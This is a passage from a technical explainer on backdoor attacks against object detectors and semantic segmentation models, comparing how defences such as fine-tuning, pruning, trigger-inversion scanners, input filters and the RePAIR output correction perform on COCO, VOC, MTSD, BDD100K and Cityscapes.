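An organisation that has the training data could instead retrain from scratch. If this took 100 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the network would process 5 million images. Fine-tuning for 100 passes through a trusted set of 2,500 images would process 250,000, or 5% as many. Adding ten search steps to each update would raise this to the equivalent of 2.75 million, or 55% of the computation needed for retraining.

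If a defence takes that much compute, the organisation might do better to clean the data and retrain, since retraining on the same poisoned images would reintroduce the backdoor. Someone with only a downloaded model and 2,500 trusted images doesn't have this option. Training a new network on so few images would remove the backdoor but lose most of what made the downloaded model useful.

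## Why do defences built for classification fail on object detection?

Most of the repairs, scanners and filters described so far assume that a model gives each image one label, but an object detector returns a list of labelled boxes. Abbasi and colleagues warn that defences for whole-image classification don't automatically carry over to object detection.

### What a detector outputs

A detector first produces far more boxes than there are objects. SSD, a common design, proposes 8,732 boxes for a 300-by-300-pixel image (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024, *ODSCAN*). Each box has a position, a size and a score for every class.

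The detector then shortens the list in two steps. It first discards boxes whose best score is below a threshold, often 0.05. It then removes duplicates through non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the higher-scoring box when two boxes with the same label overlap heavily. On COCO photographs, SSD ends up with about eight boxes per image.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two 100-by-100-pixel boxes are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover, an IoU of 0.67. With a typical cut-off of 0.5, the detector would keep only one.

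A detector can miss an object, invent one or put a box in the wrong place, so clean accuracy needs a different definition from the one used for classifiers. The standard measure is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, a tester ranks the boxes from most to least confident and, moving down the list, calculates precision (the share of boxes so far that match a real object) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for that class, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

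Many COCO results also average over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tightly drawn boxes, so even good detectors score well below 100. In *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), three detectors without backdoors scored 37, 39 and 50.

### Attacks on objects and on the background

In a misclassification attack, the trigger makes the detector assign the target class to an object, so it might label a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign. In a disappearance attack, the detector fails to report the object. In an object-generation attack, it reports an object where there is only background.

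Cheng and colleagues treat the background as an extra class, which lets them describe all three attacks in the same terms. A disappearance attack changes an object into background, and an object generation attack does the reverse. An attack that moves a box sideways does both.

The attacks also differ in how much of the image they affect. Some affect only the detection of the object that carries the trigger. In scene-level attacks, one trigger makes the detector mislabel every object in view, miss them all or detect many objects that aren't there.

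### Why the attack success rate can mislead

For a misclassification attack, the ASR is the share of triggered objects that the detector labels as the target class. Dunnett and colleagues measured it on COCO by placing the trigger on one object at a time. BadDet, an older attack, had an ASR of 99% on FCOS, a convolutional detector, but the detector still reported the correct class for 76% of the objects. The two shares add up to 175%, so at least 75% of the objects must have had both a right and a wrong label. Non-maximum suppression removed neither box because it only compares boxes with the same label.

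The true detection rate (TDR) is the share of triggered objects that the detector still labels correctly. It is especially useful for judging repairs. If the ASR falls and the TDR rises, the detector has recovered. If both are low, the detector no longer labels the stop sign as a speed-limit sign, but it doesn't label it as a stop sign either. For disappearance attacks, the two measures are equivalent, because the ASR is 100% minus the TDR.

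Some researchers have judged disappearance attacks by the fall in mAP on triggered images. This can also mislead because, as Dunnett and colleagues point out, duplicate and stray boxes lower mAP too. In one COCO test on Faster R-CNN, another common detector, mAP fell below 4 although only 44% of the triggered objects had disappeared.

### Too many predictions to choose from

Trigger inversion and adversarial fine-tuning both search for a change to the input that alters the model's prediction. A classifier makes only one prediction per image, but a detector produces several thousand boxes, so the defender has to decide which of them the search should try to change.

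*Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested the obvious fix of including every box near the chosen object, and found that the loss no longer reliably measured how well a candidate trigger worked. In a classifier, the loss falls as the candidate trigger improves. In a detector with a disappearance backdoor, the loss fell below 0.1 while the candidate trigger's attack success rate was still 0%. In a detector with a misclassification backdoor, the loss stayed above 10 and the search never found a working trigger.

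When the real trigger was stamped on an image, it substantially raised the target class's score in only about ten of the 84 boxes around the victim object. In the disappearance case, 85% of the nearby boxes already counted as background without the trigger, so the loss was low even when the attack was failing. An average over all nearby boxes mostly reflects boxes that have nothing to do with the backdoor.

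### Not knowing which attack to imitate

Adversarial fine-tuning needs a substitute for the trigger, and in classification any change that causes a wrong label can serve as one. In object detection, an attack that makes the detector misclassify an object must raise a wrong class's score above the threshold, while an attack that makes the object disappear must push every class's score below it. The defender doesn't know which attack was chosen.

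Raising the ordinary classification loss may achieve neither. Suppose a detector scores each class separately for a box around a stop sign, and the threshold is 0.3. The loss is −log(score of the true class), plus −log(1 − score) for each wrong class. The table compares two possible changes to the image when there are ten wrong classes.

| Change | Stop-sign score | Score of each wrong class | Loss | What the detector reports |
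|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.20 | 3.28 | Stop sign |
| B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.59 | Nothing |

A search for the highest loss would select change A, which does not alter the output. Change B has less than half the loss, but it removes the sign from the output.

### A diluted repair signal

A detector's ordinary training loss sums the errors from many predictions, most of which concern the background or other objects. When a defender tries to correct the response to one triggered object, these other errors can dominate the gradient.

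*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, a second paper from Dunnett's group, published in May 2026, puts a limit on this effect. Let g be the part of the gradient that comes from predictions matched to the chosen object, and r the part that comes from everything else. Suppose that

‖r‖ ≤ β‖g‖ and |g · r| ≤ ρ‖g‖²

Here β limits how large the unrelated part can be, and ρ limits how far it can help or oppose the useful part. The cosine of the angle between g and the full gradient g + r is then at least

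(1 − ρ) / (1 + β)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. If ρ = 0 and β = 9, the unrelated part is at right angles to the useful part and up to nine times as large. The bound is then 1/10. When r is exactly nine times as large, the cosine is 1/√82, or about 0.11. This is an angle of about 84 degrees, so a step in that direction does very little for the chosen object.

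These values are illustrative, and the bound is a guaranteed minimum, so the alignment in a real detector could be much better. The derivation is about the search for a harmful image change, but the same reasoning applies when the defender updates the weights. In both cases, the remedy is to compute the loss only on predictions matched to the chosen object.

### Pruning and transformers

Most pruning methods are designed for the channels of a convolutional network. Some newer detectors, such as DINO, use a transformer to turn image features into boxes, and it isn't clear which parts of the transformer's attention layers a defender should prune.

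Even where pruning is possible, it fails. The May paper applied fine-pruning to FCOS, DINO and YOLOv5, deleting between 10% and 90% of the channels. The misclassification ASR fell below 50% only after more than half the channels were gone, and by then mAP had dropped severely. The TDR did not improve, so the lower ASR reflected damage to the detectors rather than recovery from the backdoor. Against disappearance attacks, more pruning raised the ASR, because a damaged detector misses more objects.

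### Fine-tuning tests

In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM on detectors trained to find traffic signs. They used 50 or 100 clean images from the Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset (MTSD), about 2% or 4% of its training data, and repeated each repair with ten random selections of images. The attack success rate (ASR) of their own disappearance attack was between 84% and 98% before repair and stayed above 40% in most cases afterwards, even with 100 images. Misclassification backdoors remained a serious threat in all but one combination of attack, detector and repair.

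So few images would handicap any repair, but the later paper suggests that more data wouldn't have solved the problem. With 500 images from Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs in 20 classes, FT-SAM still left a median ASR of 95%. The same method had cut the average ASR to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

Cleaning the input worked no better. Dunnett and colleagues compressed images as JPEGs before giving them to the detector, hoping to destroy the trigger. At the most favourable setting, the misclassification ASR was still above 60% and the TDR below 45%. Stronger compression badly reduced mAP on ordinary images.

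These attacks assume that the attacker controls training. Making objects disappear seems harder for an attacker who can only alter the training data. On COCO, four such attacks had attack success rates between 29% and 55% on the FCOS detector, although two of them reached about 97% on DINO.

### A repair designed for detectors

An earlier repair method, in *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024), looks for inconsistencies between the modules of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. The method doesn't extend to detectors without those two stages. Dunnett's group describes the method's data needs inconsistently, saying in the January paper that it uses only clean data and in the May paper that it also needs backdoored data.

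The May paper's own repair method adapts adversarial fine-tuning to detectors and needs only clean images. It keeps the original method's two loops, an inner search for harmful image changes and an outer repair step, but redesigns both.

The inner loop picks one object and changes only the pixels inside its box. It takes 30 steps, and no pixel may change by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. For each prediction matched to the object, it uses the highest score of any wrong class, s_wrong, the highest score of any class, s_top, and the detector's threshold, τ:

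misclassification loss = softplus(τ − s_wrong)

disappearance loss = softplus(s_top − τ)

The function softplus(t) = log(1 + eᵗ) rises smoothly with t, so the first loss shrinks as a wrong class gains score, and the second shrinks as all the scores fall. The search minimises a weighted average of the two, with more weight on whichever is already smaller. This weighting should steer the search towards whichever kind of error the backdoor makes easier. A further term favours changes that make a single wrong class dominate, to avoid changes like A in the stop-sign example.

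Suppose τ is 0.3, the stop sign scores 0.9 and the best wrong class scores 0.1. The losses are 0.80 for misclassification and 1.04 for disappearance, which gives weights of 56% and 44%. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, neither weight can exceed about 73%, so the method always optimises for a mixture of the two attacks, even when one is much easier than the other.

The outer loop updates the detector's weights to minimise

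(detection loss on the clean image) + (detection loss on the changed image) + λ × average of [softplus(τ − s_true) + softplus(s_wrong − τ)]

where s_true is the score of the correct class. The average covers only predictions matched to the chosen object, which avoids the dilution problem. Its first term pushes the correct class above the threshold and its second pushes wrong classes below it. Without the second term, the detector could learn to report both labels.

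The choice of object also matters. If the detector is already unsure about an object, the search can cause an error without using the backdoor. The best version therefore picks only objects that the detector finds correctly in the clean image, and favours those it is most confident about.

The search can change each pixel by at most eight levels, so it can't reproduce the actual trigger, a blue square that changes pixels by far more. The method relies on faint changes that exploit the same weakness. Raising the limit to 32 levels made the results worse. The researchers attribute this to the search finding errors unrelated to the attack.

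The best choice for some settings depends on the detector. Searching for harmful changes on the original backdoored model throughout worked better for FCOS and YOLOv5, while searching on the model as it changed worked better for DINO. A defender who has a different detector and doesn't have the trigger would have to guess which to use.

### Results of the detector repair

The table gives median results, as percentages, with a clean set of about 5% of the training data (500 images for VOC and 100 for MTSD). "mAP kept" is mAP after repair as a share of mAP before it. The last two rows are versions of the new repair. One simply raises the classification loss on matched predictions, and the other uses the blended search described above.

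| Repair | VOC ASR | VOC TDR | VOC mAP kept | MTSD ASR | MTSD TDR | MTSD mAP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.5 | 9.8 | 98.1 | 72.2 | 35.9 | 105.3 |
| Pruning alone | 96.7 | 3.1 | 72.1 | 87.0 | 13.2 | 101.8 |
| FT-SAM | 94.8 | 15.6 | 99.5 | 65.3 | 42.7 | 93.1 |
| New repair, raising the loss | 25.4 | 56.5 | 95.3 | 5.9 | 91.2 | 95.0 |
| New repair, blended search | 16.3 | 67.6 | 90.0 | 3.7 | 86.1 | 90.5 |

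The blended search has the lowest ASR on both datasets, far below the best older results of 94.5% and 65.3%, but it reduces the detector's mAP by about a tenth. The simpler version may be the better choice on traffic signs, since it keeps more mAP and correctly labels more triggered signs, and its ASR is only two points higher.

These medians combine two misclassification attacks with one disappearance attack, so they are weighted towards misclassification, which is easier to repair. The next table gives the median ASR in per cent for each type of attack under the blended search, with and without the extra repair terms in the outer loop.

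| Outer loop | Misclassification, VOC | Misclassification, MTSD | Disappearance, VOC | Disappearance, MTSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra terms | 64.9 | 23.9 | 36.4 | 13.8 |
| With the extra terms | 12.6 | 1.4 | 37.9 | 25.1 |

The extra terms are very effective against misclassification attacks, but they don't help against disappearance attacks on VOC and make them more successful on MTSD. A defender who knew the attack was of this type could do better on MTSD by only raising the loss, which left an ASR of about 10%. If the attack type is unknown, the blended search with the extra terms is safer.

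Part of the gap between the attacks comes from how ASR counts missed objects. If a repaired detector misses a triggered object, that counts as a success for a disappearance attack but not for a misclassification attack. On VOC, the median TDR under misclassification was 67.6%, so the detector failed to label about 32% of triggered objects correctly, which is close to the 38% ASR for disappearance. On MTSD, it failed to label 14% correctly, compared with a 25% ASR for disappearance, so disappearance seems harder to repair there.

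The blended search became less effective with less clean data, but it still did much better than the older methods had with the full 5%. The figures are again median percentages.

| Clean set | VOC ASR | VOC TDR | VOC mAP kept | MTSD ASR | MTSD TDR | MTSD mAP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.3 | 67.6 | 90.0 | 3.7 | 86.1 | 90.5 |
| 2.5% | 23.9 | 65.6 | 88.0 | 15.1 | 93.1 | 87.6 |
| 1.25% | 26.9 | 54.3 | 86.2 | 10.8 | 86.9 | 91.8 |

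The smallest MTSD set has only about 25 images, and the MTSD results don't get steadily worse as the set shrinks. With so few images, which ones are chosen probably matters as much as how many there are. Simply raising the loss was less reliable at this size, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 43% on MTSD.

The repair also worked on COCO, where 1,000 clean images brought the median ASR below 33%. Repair was harder on COCO because the detectors were less accurate, so the search more often found ordinary mistakes. Tests on photographs of real signs with physical triggers typically gave results similar to the digital tests, but the TDR varied more.

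The method doesn't address object-generation attacks, because the search always starts from a real object and never covers the background. The evaluation also includes no adaptive attacker. All the backdoors came from attacks designed without this repair in mind, so the results may be too optimistic for a defender whose attacker knows about it.

### Scanners for detectors

Django and ODSCAN, from overlapping teams, both use trigger inversion and try to focus it on the few boxes that the backdoor affects. Django weights each box by its current score for the suspected target class. Boxes close to changing class get the most weight, and boxes that have already changed get less. The score that gets the most weight shifts during the search.

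ODSCAN narrows its search to a few class pairs and then to a few boxes, as the last section described. To choose the pairs, it stamps random patches on objects and keeps the five pairs in which the wrong class gains the most. It restricts the candidate trigger to a compact shape with straight sides. Because some patches can fool even clean detectors, it flags the model only if the reconstructed trigger works on at least 60% of images with an average confidence of at least 0.8.

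Cheng and colleagues compared ODSCAN with four classification scanners they had adapted to object detectors. On models from the TrojAI programme, about half of them clean, the adapted scanners were right 56% to 62% of the time, little better than guessing. ODSCAN was right 95% of the time and took an average of 431 seconds per model in one TrojAI round.

Both scanners assume that the trigger is a patch. Reese and colleagues justify this on the grounds that an attacker can stick a patch on a physical object but can't easily alter a whole scene. The scanners also assume, more doubtfully, that the backdoor links one victim class to one target class. The May paper disputes this because several known attacks, including those in its own tests, affect objects of any class.

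Studies disagree on how well ODSCAN detects models backdoored by an attack that relabels every object in the scene. Cheng and colleagues reported accuracy between 95% and 100% on three types of detector. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* tested ODSCAN on the same kind of attack, with different detectors and datasets, and found that it missed every backdoored model.

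The triggers may explain the difference. The later paper used patterns such as a chessboard and argues that ODSCAN can reconstruct only single-colour patches. Cheng and colleagues had shown that it could reconstruct a hollow circle and a traffic sign, but in that test they gave the scanner the true target class, which a real defender wouldn't know. A clean result from ODSCAN is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe from scene-level attacks.

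The later paper proposes DistScan, a scanner that checks a detector's predictions on clean images instead of searching for a trigger. It measures each class's share of the predictions before non-maximum suppression and compares these shares with the class frequencies in the training data. A large difference suggests a backdoor, on the theory that learning the attack distorts how often the detector predicts each class. DistScan classified 97% of 288 models correctly on average, including models with backdoors that make objects vanish or appear across the whole scene.

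This result is probably optimistic, because the researchers set the decision threshold to give the best accuracy on the same models. Accuracy is also sensitive to the minimum confidence for counting a prediction. Raising that minimum from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut accuracy for Faster R-CNN on COCO from 95% to 68%. In further tests with other attacks and detectors, DistScan's average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. AUROC is the chance that a scanner rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

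### Filtering images as they arrive

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, which filters images while the detector is in use. It needs only the detector's outputs, so a customer who can't inspect the weights can use it. TRACE faintly blends different backgrounds into the image, alters the foreground as well, and measures how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. Like STRIP, it relies on the trigger overriding the rest of the picture, so that confidence in a triggered object hardly changes when the background does.

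The detector's confidence also stays steady for some ordinary objects, because it has learned to recognise them too rigidly. Zhang and colleagues call these "natural backdoor objects", and a filter that relied only on steady confidence could mistake them for attacks. They report that TRACE improves AUROC by 30% over earlier filters and resists adaptive attacks.

The table compares the four methods.

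| Method | What it checks | What the defender needs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django | A finished model | Weights and 10 clean images per class | A patch trigger that links one victim class to one target |
| ODSCAN | A finished model | Weights and about 20 clean images per class | A patch trigger near the object it affects |
| DistScan | A finished model | Predictions before suppression, clean images and training class frequencies | The backdoor changes how often the detector predicts each class |
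| TRACE | Each incoming image | The detector's outputs and a set of background images | A trigger keeps confidence steady when the scene changes |

COCO has 80 classes, so ten images per class is 800 images and 20 per class is 1,600. DistScan used 800 cropped objects to check Faster R-CNN on COCO. The detector repair needed a similar amount of data, so someone who can scan a detector may also be able to repair it.

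TRACE needs little data but much more computing time once the detector is in use. According to the May paper, it runs separate searches for misclassification and disappearance, each of which passes the image through the detector several times, and this takes a prohibitive amount of computation. The paper gives no timings for TRACE, and whether the computation is prohibitive depends on the application. If the filter needed 20 passes per image, a camera recording 30 frames a second would require 600 detector runs every second. The same filter would be practical for a service that checks a few hundred uploaded photographs a day.

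## Why do defences built for classification fail on semantic segmentation?

A semantic segmentation model computes a probability for every class at each pixel of an image, then labels the pixel with the most probable class. Cityscapes photographs measure 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so each gets about 2.1 million labels. A pixel has only one label, whereas an object detector can put both a right and a wrong box on the same car. If the segmentation model labels all of a car's pixels "road", the car disappears from the output.

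In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) used a Hello Kitty picture covering about 0.6% of the image as a backdoor trigger. When it appeared on a wall or on the road, the model labelled cars elsewhere in the scene as road. The trigger didn't have to touch the cars, because a segmentation model labels each pixel partly based on its surroundings.

With 20% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 93% of car pixels in DeepLabV3, a widely used convolutional model, and had almost no effect on the rest of the image. In an outdoor test with a printed trigger, a model trained with less data poisoning labelled about 60% of car pixels as road.

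### Measuring damage to part of an image

The standard measure of segmentation quality is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, a tester counts the pixels that belong to that class in both the model's prediction and the true labels, then divides by the number that belong to it in either. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over all classes.

Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels, of which 5,000 show cars and 40,000 show road. A backdoor makes the model label 4,700 of the car pixels as road, and the model labels every other pixel correctly. With 19 classes, the results are as follows.

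| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of car pixels labelled road | 94% |
| Share of all pixels labelled correctly | 95.3% |
| IoU for car | 6% |
| IoU for road | 89.5% |
| mIoU over 19 classes | 94.5% |

The cars have almost vanished from the model's output, but both whole-image measures are still around 95%. Researchers therefore calculate the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of victim pixels that the model assigns to the target class. They also report mIoU on clean images, and on triggered images with the victim pixels left out.

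None of these three measures shows whether a repaired model recognises the cars again. If it labels them "building", the ASR is zero, and the mIoU for triggered images excludes those pixels. Tests of object detectors measure this with the true detection rate, but the segmentation papers discussed here report no equivalent.

### More than disappearing cars

*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extended the attacks beyond making objects disappear. Its backdoors also make the model label cars as people, empty road as cars, and sidewalk as road. Other versions affect only the car that carries the trigger, or work only on red cars.

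On BDD100K, a set of driving photographs, the four main attacks had ASRs between 91% and 98% on three convolutional models. Clean mIoU fell by less than one point on ConvNeXt-T, the newest of the three, and by up to ten points on PSPNet. A ten-point loss would be obvious next to a clean version of the same model, but someone who downloads a model seldom has a clean version to compare it with.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked a version of the Segment Anything Model, which outlines whatever object the user points to but doesn't name its class. Their triggers distorted, erased or invented outlines, with attack success rates of about 91%. A defence that looks for one class turning into another has no classes to compare in such a model.

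### Why an image-wide score misses a local change

The input filter STRIP superimposes other pictures on an incoming image, on the assumption that a trigger will keep the prediction steady. It measures steadiness with entropy, which is low when the model is confident and high when it is unsure. A classifier makes one prediction per image, so there is one entropy to check. Zhang and colleagues adapted STRIP to segmentation by calculating the entropy of every pixel and combining the results into a single score for the image.

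Suppose the entropy of a clean image, averaged over its pixels, has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across images. A trigger lowers the entropy of the victim pixels from 1.0 to 0.1 and leaves all other pixels unchanged. The table shows the effect on the image's average, assuming that these averages follow a normal distribution. The last column uses a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean images.

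| Victim pixels | Fall in the average | Fall in standard deviations | AUROC | Triggered images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 6% |
| 5% of the image | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 12% |
| 20% of the image | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 56% |

The entropy of the victim pixels falls by 90% in every row, but the filter does little better than guessing when those pixels make up 1% of the image.

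Averaging over each predicted class wouldn't isolate the attacked pixels, because the model now labels them as road and they would be averaged with the real road. Dividing the image into tiles might work better. Suppose there are 20 tiles, the car fills one of them, and the average entropy of a tile varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. The fall in the car's tile is then 4.5 standard deviations. A threshold that gives false alarms on 5% of images, counting all 20 tiles, would catch about 95% of triggered images. This assumes that the trigger keeps the predictions for the car's pixels steady, which would need testing.

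### Six adapted defences

Zhang and colleagues tested six defences on BDD100K against nine attacks, three from earlier papers and six of their own. Their own attacks poisoned 20% of the training images, far more than the 1% that seems realistic, but most still had attack success rates of at least 88% when they poisoned 5%.

Three of the defences change the model. Fine-tuning and pruning work as they do for classifiers. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) acts during training, using each example's loss to pick out likely poison and then training the model to unlearn those examples. The table gives the ASR in per cent for five of the attacks.

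| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning, 1% clean data | Fine-tuning, 5% | Fine-tuning, 10% | Pruning 10% of channels | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to road, Hello Kitty trigger | 83.1 | 80.2 | 52.6 | 38.7 | 82.0 | 71.8 |
| Car to road, optimised trigger | 94.3 | 90.5 | 62.0 | 52.9 | 93.4 | 77.5 |
| Car to person | 93.5 | 92.9 | 60.7 | 49.0 | 93.4 | 78.0 |
| Road to car | 98.4 | 97.6 | 72.3 | 58.1 | 98.0 | 89.6 |
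| Sidewalk to road | 93.2 | 91.9 | 68.5 | 56.3 | 94.7 | 90.9 |

Fine-tuning helped more as the clean set grew, but fine-tuning on 10% of the data still left about half of the car-to-person attack working. BDD100K has about 7,000 training images for segmentation, so 10% is about 700 images, and someone must label every pixel in each. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much fine-tuning or pruning lowered mIoU.

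Attacks still had high ASRs under ABL, which also reduced clean mIoU to between 52% and 59%, compared with 63% for a clean model. An image's training loss covers all its pixels, so a few relabelled cars barely affect it. The losses of clean and poisoned images therefore overlapped heavily, and ABL couldn't reliably tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues credit ABL with reducing one older attack's ASR to 16%, but it was only 18% without any defence.

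The other three defences are input filters. STRIP did no better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.52, and caught at most 11% of triggered images.

TeCo corrupts an image in 15 ways, including blur, noise and fog, and measures how severe each corruption must be to change the prediction. A trigger may survive some corruptions and not others, so uneven results are suspicious. A segmentation model has no single label that can change, so Zhang and colleagues counted a prediction as changed when its mIoU with the original fell below a threshold. At the most sensitive setting, TeCo caught between 12% and 38% of triggered images, and at the strictest it caught none.

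The AUROCs reported for TeCo change with the detection threshold, but a true AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. Each reported value seems to be the average of two shares, the triggered images and the clean images that the filter classified correctly. If so, the values probably understate how well TeCo's raw scores separate the two groups. In its best result, against the optimised car-to-road attack, TeCo caught 38% of triggered images and wrongly flagged about 16% of clean ones, which is better than guessing but too weak to rely on.

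Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between a model's internal channels, comparing each image with others of the same class. A street scene contains many classes, so Zhang and colleagues assigned each image to the class that covered the most pixels, such as road. Beatrix caught no more than 10% of triggered images for any attack. When they used the car class instead, it caught 55% for the sidewalk-to-road attack, but 20% or less for each of the other attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sidewalk-to-road attack is easier to catch because it changes more of the image. These tests used only 100 clean and 100 triggered images per attack.

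### How fair were the adaptations?

Pruning had little chance of working because Zhang and colleagues removed at most 10% of the channels in the final layer and left out the fine-tuning that normally follows. By comparison, Liu and colleagues had to remove 68% to 82% of a classifier's last convolutional layer before its backdoor stopped working.

More pruning alone probably wouldn't have helped, though. Lan and colleagues removed 30 of the 256 channels (12%) in DeepLabV3's last convolutional layer. Clean mIoU fell from about 73% to between 58% and 61%, and the ASR was still between 84% and 94%. At that rate, the model would be useless long before it lost 68% of its channels.

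How well fine-tuning works depends heavily on the attack. Lan and colleagues fine-tuned on 10% of the clean Cityscapes training images, which cut the ASR of their basic attack from 93% to 8%. The ASR fell only from 95% to 55% when the trigger had been placed close to the cars during training. *ConSeg* (Abbasi, Gong and colleagues, 2025) used a natural object, such as a motorcycle, as the trigger, and its attack kept an ASR above 80% after fine-tuning on 20% of the data. Plain fine-tuning also left the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers almost intact, so these failures aren't specific to segmentation.

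The same filter can also give different results in different laboratories. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, STRIP's entropy scores clearly separated clean images from those with the Hello Kitty trigger, but Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.46 for STRIP against the same type of attack. The two teams used different datasets and models, and they may also have reduced millions of pixel scores to one number in different ways. STRIP's failure in one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the idea can't work for segmentation.

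A filter that examines the image instead of the model's output avoids the averaging problem. Abbasi and colleagues tested one that checks images for unusual frequencies. It detected the Hello Kitty trigger with an average AUROC of 0.97, but the natural-object trigger with only 0.55. They also asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini whether training images looked backdoored. ChatGPT flagged 80% of the Hello Kitty images, Copilot 60% and Gemini 100%, but none of them flagged any images with natural objects. Newer assistants might do better, but a motorcycle in a street scene doesn't look suspicious.

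The largest gap is that neither Zhang and colleagues nor Abbasi and colleagues tested FT-SAM, ANP or adversarial fine-tuning, which include the strongest repairs for classifiers. Adversarial fine-tuning worked on object detectors once researchers redesigned it to avoid diluting the repair signal. It would probably need a similar change for segmentation, where the loss averages over every pixel.

### Correcting pixels without retraining

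*RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) leaves the backdoored model unchanged and corrects its output for each image. It relies on the observation that the final part of the network may label a car's pixels "road" while earlier layers still represent them as car.

They describe the attack as a transfer of probability from the victim class to the target class:

probabilities with trigger = normal probabilities + ξ × (1 for the target class, −1 for the victim class)

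Here ξ is the amount of probability transferred. Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.7 for car, 0.2 for road and 0.1 for everything else. Moving 0.25 from car to road makes both 0.45, so the label changes once ξ exceeds 0.25. If the trigger moves 0.4, car falls to 0.3 and road rises to 0.6, and moving 0.4 back would undo the attack exactly.

The defender doesn't know ξ or the two classes, so RePAIR has to estimate the correction. It starts with a pool of unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger, and works in four steps:

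1. It finds the victim and target classes. For DeepLabV3+, an updated DeepLabV3, it averages the internal features of the pixels that the model assigns to each class. It then checks which average each pixel most resembles. If many pixels resemble cars internally but come out as road, car to road is the suspected pair. SegFormer, a transformer, spreads this evidence over several layers, so the method combines them with a small logistic model.
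2. It screens the pool for images that seem safe to use as a reference, and rejects those in which the internal evidence for the victim class has collapsed. If fewer than 24 images pass, or they cover less than 75% of the classes, RePAIR makes no corrections at all.
3. In each new image, it marks pixels whose output label contradicts the internal evidence. Further tests look for attacked pixels where that evidence is weak.
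4. It moves the internal features of the marked pixels towards those of real victim pixels and runs the rest of the network again. If necessary, it also adjusts the final scores of the two classes.

A last check stops the correction from creating new target-class pixels outside the marked area.

Brosch and Maag derive a limit on the ASR that remains:

ASR after repair ≤ ASR before × [m + (1 − m) × f] + n

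Here m is the share of attacked pixels that the method fails to mark, f is the share of marked ones that are still predicted as the target class, and n accounts for victim pixels that the repair turns into the target class. With an ASR of 95% before repair, m = 2%, f = 3% and n = 0, the limit is 4.7%. The formula helps locate failures, but it guarantees little in advance because a defender can't measure m or f without triggered images and their true labels.

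### Results for RePAIR

Brosch and Maag compared RePAIR with four other defences on Cityscapes, using eight attacks at a 10% poisoning rate. One of the four, Segment Cleanse, is a 2023 adaptation of Neural Cleanse that reconstructs a trigger for objects in the scene, then retrains the last part of the model to ignore it. The table gives the average ASR over the eight attacks, with the highest in brackets, and the average clean mIoU, all as percentages.

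| Defence | DeepLabV3+ ASR | DeepLabV3+ clean mIoU | SegFormer ASR | SegFormer clean mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9 (97.4) | 73.3 | 69.1 (95.5) | 75.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 54.9 (97.7) | 37.7 | 69.9 (95.1) | 73.1 |
| Pruning | 92.1 (98.1) | 72.4 | 69.4 (95.5) | 75.5 |
| Segment Cleanse | 39.9 (96.9) | 74.1 | 63.7 (94.1) | 75.8 |
| ABL | 58.3 (94.6) | 41.0 | 23.9 (73.4) | 22.5 |
| RePAIR | 2.1 (7.9) | 74.5 | 0.1 (0.5) | 72.3 |

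The highest ASR after RePAIR was 7.86% on DeepLabV3+ and 0.54% on SegFormer, far below the worst results of the other methods. RePAIR lowered SegFormer's clean mIoU by 3.5 points and slightly raised DeepLabV3+'s. Three of the attacks on SegFormer had ASRs of only 26% to 45% before the defence, but RePAIR also stopped the five that started above 86%.

The comparison probably overstates RePAIR's advantage. Fine-tuning halved the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ and had almost no effect on SegFormer, which suggests that the settings were too aggressive for DeepLabV3+ and too gentle for SegFormer. A defender with clean labelled images would notice the halved mIoU and try different settings. Brosch and Maag also ran ABL without the recovery training that might have restored some of its lost accuracy.

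Segment Cleanse had the advantage of 1,000 clean images, about a third of the Cityscapes training set. On DeepLabV3+, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) to below 4% for four of the five attacks that make the model label cars as road. The fifth attack used a natural object as its trigger, and its ASR was 86.23% before and after the defence. The scan probably found nothing, so no retraining followed.

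RePAIR did less well on Pascal VOC, where the attacks made models label people as background. On DeepLabV3+, it reduced the ASRs of the two strong attacks from 99.7% to 8.5% and from 92.1% to 19.7%. The other three attacks had ASRs of 16% or less before repair. VOC puts everything outside its 20 object classes into one large background class, so a model often confuses objects with background even without a trigger. This makes the attacker's pair of classes harder to identify. On SegFormer, the ASR after repair was at most 0.5%.

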